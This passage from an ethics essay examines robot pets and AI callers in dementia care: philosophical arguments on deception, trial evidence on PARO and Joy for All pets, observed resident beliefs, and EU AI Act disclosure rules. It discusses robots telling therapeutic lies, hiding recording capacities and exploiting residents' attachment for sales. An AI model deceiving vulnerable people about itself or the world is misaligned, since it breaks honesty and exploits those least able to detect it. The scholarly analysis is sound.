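Her reaction on Monday, while she knew the truth, is also good evidence. If she laughed and asked when it would ring again, the calls probably give her something that doesn't depend on the mistake, and forgetting has done her little harm. If she said she didn't want to talk to a computer, and staff waited until she had forgotten before putting the call through, they used her illness to get around her refusal, which is wrong even though everything they told her was true.

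When a user forgets that she is talking to a machine, someone usually notices before long. She may mention Christmas in a way that shows she believes it is a person, and from then on whoever noticed is choosing whether to correct her.

### Whether comfort that rests on a mistake is worth having

The best-known attack on robot companions denies that the resident gains much from her mistake, even if she enjoys it. In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) discusses AIBO, a robot dog that Sony advertised as "a true companion with real emotions". He argues that the most important benefits of a pet come from a relationship with a creature that has experiences of its own. A robot has none, so someone who gets those benefits from a robot must believe, consciously or not, that it has feelings. In Sparrow's view, happiness that comes from such a belief adds nothing to a person's life, and people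 have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.

To support this, Sparrow imagines connecting elderly grandparents to a virtual reality machine. They would believe they were going to balls and skiing downhill while they lay in a drab nursing home room with almost no visitors. They would be overjoyed, but few people would think their family had treated them well.

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, extend the argument to robots in aged care. Most people want to be loved, not just to believe they are, so an illusion of love does not give them what they want. Deceiving them for their own happiness also treats them as objects to manage. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, likewise puts the objective elements of welfare ahead of happiness.

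Sparrow has no objection to giving an ageing relative a robot dog as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. But if the relative starts to treat it as a real pet, he thinks the giver has done them a disservice, and has wronged them if the giver hoped for this or foresaw it. This rule is demanding in dementia care, where staff can often foresee the mistake.

Sharkey and Wood, in *The Paro seal robot*, reply that people can act as if a robot were alive without believing it, much as drivers plead with their cars. Sharkey watched a man with dementia enjoy the seal PARO and talk about pets he had owned, but the man also told the robot, "whoever made you was very clever". Sparrow had anticipated this kind of reply, and argued that people who say they love a robot as they would a real pet, while admitting that it is a robot, must have mistaken beliefs at a subconscious level. This defence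 is weak because it is hard to see what could count as evidence that someone lacks such a belief. Sparrow also accepts that warm, soft artificial fur might relax people as a real animal's does, and that benefit doesn't seem to require any belief about whether the robot is an animal.

Sparrow and Sparrow accept that people may enjoy a robot without any delusion. They compare this enjoyment to having an interesting view from the window, and doubt that it would improve anyone's well-being much or for long. Trials can test this claim. Wang and colleagues suggest that the illusion itself may produce the therapeutic effects, which would support the Sparrows' case.

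A person with dementia who can no longer form an accurate picture of the world can hardly have a duty to do so. Maartje Schermer, a Dutch medical ethicist, argues that the importance of truth in dementia care depends on what the person can still grasp. The story about the grandparents also compares an illusion with a true picture, but Sandra, who is looking for her dead mother, already has a false one. Telling her a comforting untruth may only replace a false belief that frightens her with one that doesn't.

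The Sparrows' argument still applies to Sandra. Other people still have a duty not to mislead her, even after her own duty has lapsed, and if she cared all her life about having real friends, that is a reason to find her some. Sparrow also points out that if contentment is all that matters, "happy pills" would be simpler than robots. A home that defends its robot seal only by saying that it keeps residents calm could defend sedation in the same way.

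Sparrow and Sparrow's most practical proposal is to bring together a representative group of older people, give them time and access to both roboticists and critics, and ask whether they would want robots in these roles. The choice must include other options, such as a shorter visit from a person, rather than just a robot or nobody. A care home could do this on a small scale with residents in the early stages of dementia.

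### Deception without a deceiver

Sharkey and Sharkey argue that a person who falsely believes a robot cares about her is deceived, even if nobody meant her to believe it. Their best example is doll therapy. Manufacturers made the dolls as toys for children, but some people with dementia come to believe their doll is a real baby, try to feed it, and even give up their own bed so it can sleep well.

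In their view, whether such a deception is wrong depends on its likely effects on the person and on society. Someone might neglect other people for the robot, worry about it, tell it things she would not want others to know, or follow its bad advice. Her family might visit less because they think she now has company.

This makes deception very easy to commit. A coat on a door can look like an intruder at night, but it would be odd to accuse whoever hung it there of deception. Sharkey and Sharkey also appeal to animals that deceive without intending to, such as moths whose colouring hides them from birds. But the moth differs from the coat because natural selection spread its colouring for the very reason that it fools birds.

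A robot's feature can survive because it misleads people, even if no designer wanted to mislead anyone. For example, if buyers prefer a robot seal that whimpers, the company keeps the whimper. Sharkey and Sharkey hold developers and sellers partly responsible for a deception only when it is harmful and they should have foreseen it. For sensitive uses such as the care of vulnerable older people, they would reverse the burden of proof and prohibit a robot unless its maker shows convincing evidence of benefit, as drug companies must for their drugs.

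Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, set a much higher bar for deception. According to the Sharkeys, they count a robot as deceptive only if someone intentionally uses its design to make people believe it is a real human or animal, and they count the deception as wrong only if it manipulates people for the deceiver's own ends. PARO clearly isn't deceptive by this standard, since it can comfort people who know it isn't a seal. An advantage of this standard is that nurses aren't automatically guilty of deception when they give someone a furry robot.

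The narrow definition leaves out mistakes that matter a great deal to the person who makes them, such as worrying that a robot is lonely or waiting for rice that a computer program offered. The test of motive is also too lenient, because it would clear the kind nurse who disguised paracetamol as a drink. A defender of the narrow definition could answer that these are real harms, and that a home should prevent them without calling them deception. That is reasonable, but it means a home can't rely on the narrow definition alone, because a robot that isn't deceptive by that definition may still do harm.

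### Magic shows, permitted lies and betrayal

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, compares machines that create illusions to stage magic. The designer, the machine and the user create the illusion together, as a performance. People at a magic show are not victims, because they know that they are watching tricks. On this relational view, the same robot seal can be deceptive for one resident but not for another. One resident may joke with her daughter about buying it fish. Another, who doesn't know that there is an illusion, may save her biscuits for the seal because a care worker added to the illusion by saying that it was hungry.

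Sharkey and Sharkey object that the comparison suits audiences who know something about robots much better than it suits young children and people with cognitive limitations. A defender of Coeckelbergh could reply that the relational view correctly identifies the problem, since the second resident is taking part in a show without having agreed to it. The relational view is less helpful as a rule for staff, because a person with dementia may know for only part of the day that it is a show.

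Matthias (2015), in *Robot lies in health care*, gives four conditions under which a healthcare robot may deceive. As Cox, Cheong and Ooi (2023) summarise them in *The use of deception in dementia-care robots*, the lie must be in the patient's best interests, increase the patient's autonomy, not lead to harm, and be transparent.

An exercise robot might say, "I'd love to see the garden," to a man who rarely leaves his chair. The walk is good for him, helps him stay independent and, we can suppose, is safe. The robot has no such wish, but a man without dementia can work that out, so the lie is transparent to him. A man with moderate dementia may not be able to, and then the last condition, transparency, fails for the patients people most want to deceive out of kindness. Being open with a proxy, a person authorised to decide for him, could save the condition, but he would then have only as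 much protection as his proxy gives him.

Danaher classifies robotic deception by what the misleading signal is about. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the outside world, for example by telling Sandra that her mother is on her way. In superficial state deception, it appears to have a capacity or feeling that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity that it has, for example by turning its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

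Danaher argues that companion robots' apparent feelings usually aren't deceptive, although most critics worry that they are. Because nobody can look directly into another mind, people judge whether a partner loves them by the partner's behaviour, and Danaher would judge a robot the same way. If its behaviour is consistent and complete enough, people are entitled to treat its affection as genuine. Appearance alone is not enough. Painted eyes, for example, don't show that a robot can see.

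The argument requires somebody to check the robot's behaviour. A person who forgets each visit can't compare this week's with last week's, so she may accept the painted eyes as evidence of feeling. Others could check for her, but they would probably find that a robot seal's affection is very incomplete, since it will not fetch help if she falls. The whimper can also be explained without feelings, because engineers built it to resemble a real animal's. And the argument is about whether a robot has feelings, so it helps little when a resident mistakes a machine caller for a woman.

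Danaher is more useful on hidden capacities. A robot that acts as a friend builds a close relationship with a person, and using that relationship against the person's interests is a betrayal. This applies to the telephone calls, because the resident may tell the young lady that she has stopped taking her tablets without knowing that a social worker will read about it. The social worker means well and the information may save the resident's life, so this is very different from a company collecting her confidences to sell her things. But the resident would probably mind more about who is listening than about whether the voice has feelings, so an explanation of the calls should start with who is listening.

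### Whether a carer's permission covers a machine

Suppose Sandra's family and care team have agreed that staff may tell her that her mother is coming tomorrow. Cox and colleagues ask whether robots should tell white lies like this. They point out that a robot that fully copied a human carer would sometimes deceive people, and that better language models make this more feasible. They reach no verdict. Danaher thinks that if a human may mislead someone about a fact in the outside world, it is unclear why a robot should have to meet a different standard.

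It is sensible to hold machines and carers to the same standard, but defenders of therapeutic lies attach conditions to it. They expect a carer to know the person, to consider truthful replies first, and to watch what happens after the lie. That standard doesn't permit a machine to lie if it can't do these things.

Knowing Sandra partly means knowing facts about her, and a machine could do well at that. It can store her life history and care plan, and it would give the agreed answer every time, whereas human staff often contradict each other. But the right answer changes. Cox and colleagues note that a therapeutic lie can lose its effect with use, so that carers need new ones, and that people in the early stages of dementia may do better with the truth. A robot would have to judge how impaired each person is before deciding whether to lie, and perhaps invent the lie. If it overestimates the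 impairment of a woman with mild dementia and lies to her, she may well notice the lie.

The machine also has to detect when a lie is going wrong. A care worker can see Sandra's face fall and respond differently, but a telephone service can't see her, and the robot system in the Japanese nursing home misheard most of what residents told it. A cheerful "She'll be here tomorrow!" in reply to a sentence the software didn't understand could easily make things worse. Human staff are not always attentive either, and many of the untruths that Murray and colleagues recorded were automatic, but that is a reason to train staff rather than have machines do the same.

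When a nurse lies badly, the family can complain about that nurse. Responsibility for a robot's lie is spread among designers, programmers, marketers and the home that bought it, and Sharkey and Sharkey rightly reject blaming the robot. One advantage of machines is that software can keep a record of everything it says. Murray had to work on the wards for months to collect the staff's untruths, whereas a manager could read a robot's in an afternoon. Cox and colleagues add that if one company holds all these records, it may be more exposed to lawsuits or need stricter oversight.

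Mistakes about when to lie do more harm at scale. A care worker who misjudges this affects one unit, while a service that calls tens of thousands of people and makes the same mistake affects everyone who meets its criteria on the same day, and nobody has considered most of them individually. Such lies could also damage trust among people who have no impairment. Once the public knows that a service lies to people it judges to be confused, anyone who gets a surprising answer has reason to wonder whether it has judged them confused.

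Companies may also have a financial motive to deceive. A carer who lies for convenience gains a few quiet minutes, while a company whose robot tells people that it missed them may gain a subscription. Sharkey and Sharkey report the worry that companies could use people's bonds with robots to sell products, and Danaher suggests always asking whose motives a robot's signals serve. A shortage of time sometimes excuses a human carer's lie, but it is a poor excuse for a machine that could listen to Sandra talk about her mother for an hour. Cox and colleagues similarly say that deceptions caused by a lack of resources would be less acceptable from a robot.

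Public tolerance doesn't settle whether this kind of deception is acceptable. Cox and colleagues cite a nursing home study in which people who had worried that robot pets would deceive residents mostly became comfortable with them after seeing them in use. They expect acceptance to grow as robots spread. But a robot pet that a resident mistakes for a cat deceives her much less seriously than a robot that makes up news about her mother. The people who became comfortable were also not necessarily the ones the robots might deceive.

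So permission to tell therapeutic lies should not automatically extend to a machine. Without that permission, a robot can still ask Sandra what her mother was like, and call a member of staff if she stays upset. A home might go further and let the robot repeat one sentence that her team has agreed for her, provided staff hear about each use and can withdraw it. The home should not let the robot decide whom to lie to or make up the lies. Untruths about the machine itself need an even stricter rule, because telling Sandra that the robot missed her also helps to sell robots, while telling her that her mother is safe can be purely for her sake.

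## What people with dementia believe about robots, and what robot pets do for them

Sparrow objects to robot dogs because he assumes that someone who loves one must be mistaken about it, and that the benefit depends on the mistake. Studies of people with dementia can partly test both assumptions. The scoping review by Wang and colleagues is the widest collection of these studies, covering 26 studies, 558 people with dementia and 21 robots. A scoping review summarizes what studies have reported without combining their results into one estimate.

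### What people heard about the robots

The reviewers searched six databases for research from the previous ten years and kept only studies that describe how people with dementia responded to a physical robot. Twelve of the robots looked like animals, including PARO, the Joy for All cat and dog, and the robotic cat JustoCat. Eight had human features, such as Hiro, which babbles and cries like a baby.

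The total of 558 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A quarter of these people (138) were the PARO group of one Australian trial, and the paper describes the responses of only five of them. Only 14 studies reported how severe their participants' dementia was. In those studies, 57% had mild dementia, 30% moderate and 13% severe, so the review has the least evidence about people with severe dementia, who are the most likely to misunderstand a robot.

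Only seven of the 26 studies describe how the robot was introduced. Four presented it as a robot, two were neutral, and in one the staff and an experimenter treated the robot, Hiro, like a human baby from the start. The label "neutral" doesn't fit one of those two studies well. Its robot, Sanne, has a hard shell and drives around the floor, and the people introducing it called it a floor cleaner seven times, a cat six times and "it" five times. In the 19 studies that don't describe the introduction, a reader can't tell whether a resident who tried to feed a robot had forgotten an explanation or never had one.

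Staff and researchers did not always stick to an honest introduction either. Of the thirteen studies that describe what they said about the robot during sessions, eight report that somebody explained what it was, five report that somebody encouraged the illusion that it was alive, and some report both. Caregivers in a Swedish study presented JustoCat as a robotic pet and not a live animal, but their prompts included "Is it breathing?" In a Canadian hospital, staff told a patient that PARO was a social robot with sensors in its whiskers, and also that they thought it liked him.

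None of the 26 studies reports debriefing participants by telling them afterwards what the robot was. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the researchers skipped this step or just didn't mention it.

### Six patterns of response

Wang and colleagues sorted the reported responses into six patterns. People attributed biological traits to the robots. When somebody switched off Miro, an animal-like robot, residents said it might be sick. A woman asked whether a Joy for All cat was injured, because she had never seen it jump or walk.

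People with dementia also gave robots a sex or an age. One resident guessed that the humanoid robot Pepper was eleven or twelve. They also believed robots had thoughts and intentions. For example, when the robot Hiro babbled, one person thought it was introducing itself and reported that its name was Kentaro.

Some people gave a robot a role from their own lives. One participant treated Telenoid, a robot that a person in another room speaks through, as a student, and took books from the shelf to discuss with it. One woman called herself "Mama" when talking to Sanne, coaxed it towards her, and then ordered it to go home. Others felt sorry for a robot or tried to look after it. When Hiro cried, a woman with severe dementia tried to undress it, apparently to check its nappy, and another participant said, "I can't breastfeed him."

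The remaining pattern is ambivalence, in which the same person treats a robot as a machine at one moment and as a living thing at another.

The reviewers do not count such behaviour as proof of deception, since people without dementia do the same. It can be very hard to tell what someone means by it. For example, Ryan, a talking robot with an animated female face, could say that it was hungry. One participant with mild dementia said, "I would like to take her out to dinner, but she wasn't hungry." The remark may equally have reflected a false belief or been a joke.

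### Beliefs that come and go

The Swedish researchers tested JustoCat for seven weeks with four people who had severe dementia. One of them recognised it as a robot on some days and took it for a real cat on others, and its purring and breathing seemed to influence which they believed. The caregivers had presented it honestly, but this evidently did not stop the person from sometimes believing it was real.

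Movement had a similar effect in another Swedish study, which used the Joy for All cat and dog. Caregivers said most residents understood that the animals were not real but often changed their minds when one moved.

A person can apparently see a robot pet as both alive and a machine at the same time. Someone in a British study said that the poor cat had two broken legs, then added, "Good job it's not real!" A patient in the Canadian hospital told PARO, "I love you," but also said, while scratching its tummy, "There are his batteries. He's not dead yet."

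The most detailed account of these shifts is *The Woman with the Dog* (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), which describes five months of fieldwork in a Danish nursing home for people with dementia. For much of that time, the anthropologist Simone Felding carried a Joy for All cat or dog around and talked with residents. A resident called Petra asked her whether the dog needed to pee and whether it had a nappy. Petra helped the dog stand up and asked if it had fallen asleep. Then she said there must be something stiffening inside "that doll".

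Another resident, Hanne, declined to hold the cat because she was allergic to cats. Felding explained that it was mechanical and had batteries. Hanne laughed, told Felding not to try to fool her, and after more reassurance agreed to hold it. As soon as she had it, she yelled that it itched. Felding couldn't tell whether Hanne had gone back to thinking the cat was real. Hanne may still have believed it was mechanical and felt the itch anyway, as people start scratching when someone mentions head lice.

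So a single check of what a person believes is unreliable. Petra would have given different answers a few minutes apart, and both might have been sincere.

### Quick impressions and slow corrections

Wang and colleagues explain these shifts with dual-process theory, which distinguishes two kinds of thinking. Type 1 is fast and automatic, as when a resident feels fur, hears a purr and has the impression of a cat. Type 2 is slower and more deliberate and can correct that impression, for instance when she reflects that the cat has not left the armchair all week. Dementia can make this correction less reliable, and how reliable it is may depend on the situation.

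On this account, two people who stroke the same robot and call it a good boy may understand it differently. One knows it is a machine and has chosen to play along, which the reviewers call a willing suspension of disbelief. The other has formed a quick impression and has not corrected it through slower thought. Only the second is the kind of deception that worries Wang and colleagues.

The theory fits the observations well. It explains why a robot's movements can bring back a belief that an explanation had removed, and why a person might recognise the robot as a robot on a good day but not on a bad one. But the reviewers proposed it after reading the studies, none of which tested it. It is also hard for carers to apply, because they can see a person stroking the robot but not whether a correction has taken place.

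The review could not single out deceptive design features because each robot combines several. Wang and colleagues group the features into signs of life, such as breathing or a heartbeat; signs of social intention, such as a cat rolling over to be tickled; resemblance to a familiar animal or person; and features that show the robot is a machine, such as hard plastic or clumsy movement. Testing one feature would mean changing it and keeping everything else the same, and none of the evidence in the review allows that comparison. A Joy for All cat has fur, purrs and rolls over, so if a resident offers it a biscuit, the reason might be any of these features or what the staff said about it. Most of the reports also come from carers and researchers, who had to infer what the person believed.

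The Joy for All pets have a mute setting, so researchers could easily give the same residents the same cat with and without its sounds and record how often the residents try to feed it.

Large eyes, round faces and baby-like noises make people want to give care, and the reviewers suspect that this urge might override what a person knows about the robot. They suggest that designers could keep some machine-like features to counter this, which is a sensible but untested idea.

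They also argue that staff might be justified in using a robot that deceives someone if its therapeutic benefits greatly exceed the ethical risks. So it matters how large the benefits are, and whether the person would lose them by knowing the truth.

### The trial with a switched-off seal

Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, ran the trial that comes closest to answering this. They randomly assigned 28 care homes in Queensland, with 415 residents who had dementia, to three conditions. In nine homes, 138 residents received PARO, the robotic seal, for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten homes, 140 residents received a PARO with its robotic functions disabled, on the same schedule. The other 137 residents, in nine homes, received their usual care.

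A research assistant handed over the seal with the same short script each time, then left the resident to do as they liked with it. In most other studies, a person sits with the resident and encourages them, so any benefit may come from that person's company. Trained coders used video to measure how long each resident looked at the seal, talked, seemed pleased or was agitated. Care staff also rated agitation on a questionnaire.

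The table gives the results after ten weeks as Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a number of standard deviations. The researchers count 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium. They could not compare engagement with the seal against usual care, because the usual-care homes had no seal.

| Outcome | PARO against switched-off PARO | PARO against usual care | Switched-off PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
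| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | not compared | not compared |
| Positive talk | 0.29 more | not compared | not compared |
| Pleasure | no significant difference | 0.20 more | no significant difference |
| Neutral expression | no significant difference | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
| Agitation on video | no significant difference | 0.12 less | no significant difference |
| Agitation rated by staff | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
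| Anger, anxiety, sadness | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

The working PARO held people's attention better than the switched-off one and got them to talk a little more, but its effects on mood and agitation were small even compared with usual care. Some of the appeal was novelty. In the first week, residents with the working PARO showed clearly more pleasure than those with the switched-off one (0.59), but by week five the difference was no longer significant. Five weeks after the sessions ended, the researchers found little sign of lasting benefit.

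Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy may be an effective choice when money is short. A PARO costs about €6,000.

### Whether the benefit depends on the mistake

The switched-off seal has the same fur, weight and face as PARO but does not move or make sounds, and movement often led the Swedish residents to think a robot was alive. If people enjoyed PARO mainly because they took it for a living animal, the working version should have given them clearly more pleasure than the switched-off one, but after ten weeks the trial did not show that it did.

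The trial found no clear difference between PARO and the switched-off seal, but that doesn't show they work equally well. On the trial's measure of pleasure, PARO scored 1.12 points higher than usual care and the switched-off seal scored 0.32 higher. The estimated difference between the two seals was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 1.74. The results are therefore compatible with no advantage for the working robot, but also with an advantage larger than the 1.12 points estimated for PARO over usual care.

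The trial also didn't measure what residents believed. They had severe cognitive impairment on average. Some may have thought the motionless seal was a real seal asleep, and others may have enjoyed the moving seal as a clever machine. The trial tested movement and sound, which probably affect belief but also make an object more interesting to anyone.

Jones, Moyle and colleagues (2018), in *Does Cognitive Impairment and Agitation in Dementia Influence Intervention Effectiveness?*, later analysed which residents responded best to the working PARO. People with milder cognitive impairment and less agitation gained more, according to the summary in *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people*. False beliefs about robots are probably more common in severe dementia, so if the benefit came from those beliefs, people with severe dementia would be expected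 to gain more. But they may respond less to most activities, which could hide an effect of belief.

Some people enjoy a robot while knowing that it is one. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which people with mild dementia chose to regard PARO as a real seal, though they knew it was a robot. In the Danish home, a resident called Annette told Felding that the robot dog was sweet, almost irresistible and a very good imitation. She also found it "weird" that Felding had become so fond of it.

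The Sparrows' claim that people get little from a robot they know to be a robot is therefore too strong for people like Annette, though they may be right that the pleasure is modest and fades. Nobody has shown what happens to a person who believes the robot is a living animal and then learns that it isn't. Researchers could run a direct test by giving two groups the same robot, telling one group plainly that it is a machine, leaving its nature vague for the other, and recording mood and belief in both groups over several weeks.

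### Other trials and reviews

Pooled results look somewhat better than the Australian trial's, mainly for agitation. Abbott, Orr and colleagues (2019), in *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents*, combined trials comparing PARO with usual care and found that it reduced agitation by 0.32 standard deviations but had no effect on depression. They also report that a robot cat had no significant effect on agitation compared with a plush toy. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* pooled three studies with 214 people and found a similar reduction in agitation (0.37) and no significant effect on depression or quality of life.

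An effect of that size could be worthwhile for a resident who spends her afternoons in distress. But a comparison with usual care cannot show how much of the effect is due to the robot itself rather than the attention and novelty that come with it.

The evidence for cheaper robots is weaker. A Joy for All pet costs about €110 to €130. *Impacts of Low-cost Robotic Pets for Older Adults and People With Dementia* found five studies that reported less agitation with pets of this kind. Only one measured agitation with a standard scale, and it found a significant improvement but no change in the use of psychotropic or pain medication.

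More recent trials have not settled the question of belief. In *PARO ROBOT INTERACTION DECREASES PAIN AND AGITATION SCORES IN HOSPITALIZED OLDER ADULTS*, Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023) gave 45 hospital patients with dementia, delirium or both two one-hour sessions with PARO, while 42 others spent time with a research assistant. This comparison controls fairly for attention, but it cannot show whether a lifelike robot helps more than an inert one. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, Japanese researchers compared one hour a week with PARO to three hours a week in six group homes, and had no group without the robot. They considered PARO's effectiveness already well enough supported, which is optimistic given the results with the switched-off seal.

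### When the robot seems hungry, hurt or dead

Most reports of harm are anecdotes from small studies, so they show what can happen but not how often.

Some people with dementia worry about feeding their robot pets. In a British study, people with dementia often asked about giving the Joy for All robot cat food or letting it out. Some took its meowing as a request and became distressed when they couldn't meet it. This kind of worry can also put people at risk of physical injury. A care professional in Ireland, interviewed for *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023), described a resident who could not safely walk alone but kept getting up to fetch milk for her robot, and who grew irritated when staff stopped her. However, a caregiver in another study described a woman who simply enjoyed feeding the robot.

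A robot that stops moving, or moves oddly, can seem ill or dead. Someone looked at a simple toy dog and said, "dead, poor old sod". The Joy for All cat leans back dramatically as part of its normal routine. Felding, Teupen and colleagues report in *Playfulness and disruptions* (2025) that this startled a resident called Erik so badly the first time that a staff member came over to explain that the cat had not died.

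Taking a robot away can be distressing too. In one of the Swedish studies, a resident screamed and searched for the Joy for All dog when staff took it away to clean it and change its battery. An Irish resident became so possessive of a robot pet that she wouldn't let anyone else hold it, and the home was trying to get more.

Among these reports, only the Australian trial measured a harm. Residents with the working PARO showed more anger than those in usual care in week one (0.20) and week five (0.26), and more than those with the switched-off seal in week five (0.22). Moyle and colleagues reviewed the videos and found that a small group of residents accounted for the anger, which was not directed at PARO. They were angry because PARO had interrupted what they were doing, because other residents kept handling it, or because someone took it away. The difference in anger was not significant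 at week ten.

Infantilisation, or treating an adult like a child, is harder to assess. Koh and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which a few relatives and care staff raised this concern about robot pets, while others gave more weight to residents' improved mood. A resident may be content while her daughter finds the sight humiliating, and the daughter may have a good idea of what her mother would once have thought.

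The best reply to the objection that robot pets are infantilising is that adults play too, as Felding's fieldwork shows. Erik pulled faces at the robot cat, acted shocked, or perhaps was shocked, and made Felding laugh. He also put words together in sentences that she had not heard from him before. Whether play is infantilising depends a good deal on whether the resident started it and can stop it, as Erik did when he told the cat to get lost.

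The harms of robot pets depend on false belief more clearly than the benefits do. A resident can enjoy a robot cat's soft fur without thinking it is alive, but one who risks a fall to fetch it milk almost certainly thinks it needs feeding. Not every harm requires a false belief, since people can be possessive about something they know is a toy. Still, even apart from honesty, residents' welfare gives a home a practical reason to avoid strengthening the belief that a robot is alive. Telling a resident "The cat's waiting for you" may get her out of bed in the morning, but it may also make her anxious about leaving the cat at lunchtime.

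### What patients and staff say about robot pets

Hung and colleagues (2021) asked what PARO meant to ten patients in the Canadian hospital, two with mild, five with moderate and three with severe dementia. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, PARO gave patients positive feelings, comfort and a sense of safety, and helped them connect with other people. One patient called it "my pet". Another, Max, took its gaze and cooing as affection. He teased it as if it had changed its mind when it turned its head down, and cheered when it looked at him again.

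Staff had told Max that PARO seemed to like him, so he may have been accepting their suggestion or joining in their joke, rather than being deceived by the robot's design.

Not everyone likes robot pets. While Erik was playing, a woman at the same table asked Felding to make the cat shut up and called it stupid. Another resident, Per, thought Felding was the one meowing and angrily asked whether she couldn't say anything else. Felding muted the cat.

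Koh and colleagues interviewed 12 care professionals and 10 managers from eight Irish nursing homes in 2021. All of them thought staff should match a robot to the resident's life history, including which animals, if any, the resident liked. Interviewees who had used robot pets said they calmed residents and kept them company. They also described residents becoming attached to the robots, which they did not necessarily see as a problem. They disagreed about whether to treat a robot as if it were alive. All 22 watched a short video about PARO and the Joy for All cat before the interview, but only seven had used a robot pet with residents, so many of these opinions are predictions.

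Most of the interviewees described the robots as realistic, and some thought this helped residents accept them. One said that a robot "has to look like the animals" it imitates, especially for someone with dementia. This view conflicts with the reviewers' proposal to keep machine-like features as a safeguard. The conflict is partly about timing, since realism may help a resident accept a robot in the first week but make her worry about feeding it by the fourth. Staff can adjust for this to some extent, for example by leaving the sound on for a woman who jokes about the batteries and muting the cat for one who hears it begging.

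Staff also hope that robots will save them time, but the evidence is discouraging. The Danish home had owned PARO seals since 2007, but when Felding arrived, one no longer worked after going through the washing machine, and the other was locked in an office and would not turn on. The newer cats and dogs were in cupboards and an attic. When she told two staff members that the robots did not work without someone to help, they were visibly disappointed, and one said, "That was kind of the whole point." Moyle and colleagues showed that residents can use PARO alone for 15 minutes, but they too say that it should not replace staff time, and suggest using it when staff are unavoidably busy.

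### Finding out what a person believes

If a carer asks, "Do you think this is a real cat?", a resident who can't remember may guess, or feel that she is failing another memory test. The question can also change what it is meant to measure. Petra was laughing with the robot dog when Annette asked her whether its batteries needed changing. Petra's expression changed, and her joy seemed to Felding to disappear.

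It is usually better to say something true and brief about the robot and listen to the response. Wang and colleagues recommend mentioning its capabilities, such as the sensors in its whiskers, without technical detail. If the resident replies "How clever", that suggests she has understood that it is a device. Asking "Does he bite?" suggests that she hasn't, or that she is joking, and her tone may show which.

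The questions a resident asks unprompted are often the best evidence of what they believe about a robot. Someone who asks when the cat last ate thinks of it differently from someone who asks what it cost. The carer can learn more by following up with an open question. In a Japanese study, a woman with dementia asked whether PARO was a seal, and the relative caring for her asked if she knew where it had come from. "Maybe somewhere cold?" she said. Her reply showed that she was thinking of an animal, and nobody had told her that she was right or wrong. Carers should not use such follow-up questions to avoid answering a sincere question.

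Remarks that fit either belief also work. If the robot has stopped moving, the carer can say, "It's gone quiet," and see whether the resident answers that it is asleep or that it needs charging. Asking "What would you call it?" is safer than stating a fact about the robot. When Felding told a resident that the robot had no name, the resident, who thought it was Felding's pet, was angry with her.

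People's actions are often a better guide to what they believe about a robot than their affectionate talk, particularly when they give something up for it. A resident may kiss a robot seal while knowing what it is. If she saves half her dinner for it, refuses to leave the room without it or cries when somebody removes the battery, that suggests she thinks it has needs, though she may still know that it is a machine. The carer should therefore consider separately whether she thinks it is alive, whether she thinks it has feelings and whether she feels responsible for it.

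These observations need repeating at different times of day, if possible when no other resident is there to supply the answer. Notes should record what happened and when. "Tuesday, 5 p.m., asked if the cat had been fed" is more useful to the next shift than "thinks the cat is real", because the person's belief may change within hours.

Sometimes even careful observation can't establish what a person believes about a robot. Felding knew Erik well by the end of her fieldwork and still couldn't say whether he was pretending the robot was a cat or believed it was one. Staff didn't need to know, because he was enjoying himself and could send the robot away. The Irish resident who kept getting up for milk needed help straight away, whatever she believed about her robot.

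## What laws and official guidance require

Few of the robot studies report what participants were told about the robot. A company that sells such a robot in the European Union now has a legal duty to disclose that it is an AI. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design the system so that it informs them they are dealing with an AI. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, including to products already on the market.

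The fullest explanation of this duty is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the Commission wrote them for the authorities that enforce the Act, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

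### Whether the law covers the product

Article 50(1) applies if the product is an AI system and the provider intends it to interact directly with people. The Commission reads "interact" broadly to include speech, text and physical actions, so stroking a robot that wriggles in response counts as interaction. The Commission's examples include AI companions, humanoid robots and robotic companion pets.

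A simple robot cat may still fall outside the law. The Act defines an AI system, roughly, as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. The Commission gives out-of-office emails as an example of something too simple to count. A robot cat whose software only makes it purr when a sensor detects a hand is similarly simple, so Article 50(1) almost certainly doesn't apply to it. PARO is a harder case because it can learn to respond to a new name. A robot cat that runs on a language model is clearly an AI system.

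Two robot cats that look and sound the same can therefore have different legal positions, even though a resident who believes either one is alive is equally mistaken. This distinction makes some sense in a law about AI, but a care home should not conclude that the simpler cat needs no explanation. EU consumer law also forbids traders to mislead people about the main characteristics of any product. That mostly protects the buyer, such as a resident's daughter, who can already read on the box that the cat is a robot.

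Systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act. A university that builds a talking robot just for a dementia study doesn't have to include the notice, though research ethics and data protection rules still apply. The exemption ends if the university later offers the same robot to care homes.

### Who has the duty

The duty in Article 50(1) falls on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A care home that buys a robot is a "deployer", and Article 50(1) doesn't require it to tell residents anything. A care worker who says a robot dog is alive may be breaking a professional code, but not this article. A home becomes a provider if it builds its own chatbot, or modifies an existing one and offers it under the home's name.

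If a robot uses emotion recognition, for instance to infer from a resident's voice that she is sad, Article 50(3) requires the care home itself, as the deployer, to inform the people exposed to it. Many residents would probably care more about this than about whether the robot is an AI, since it concerns what the robot infers about them.

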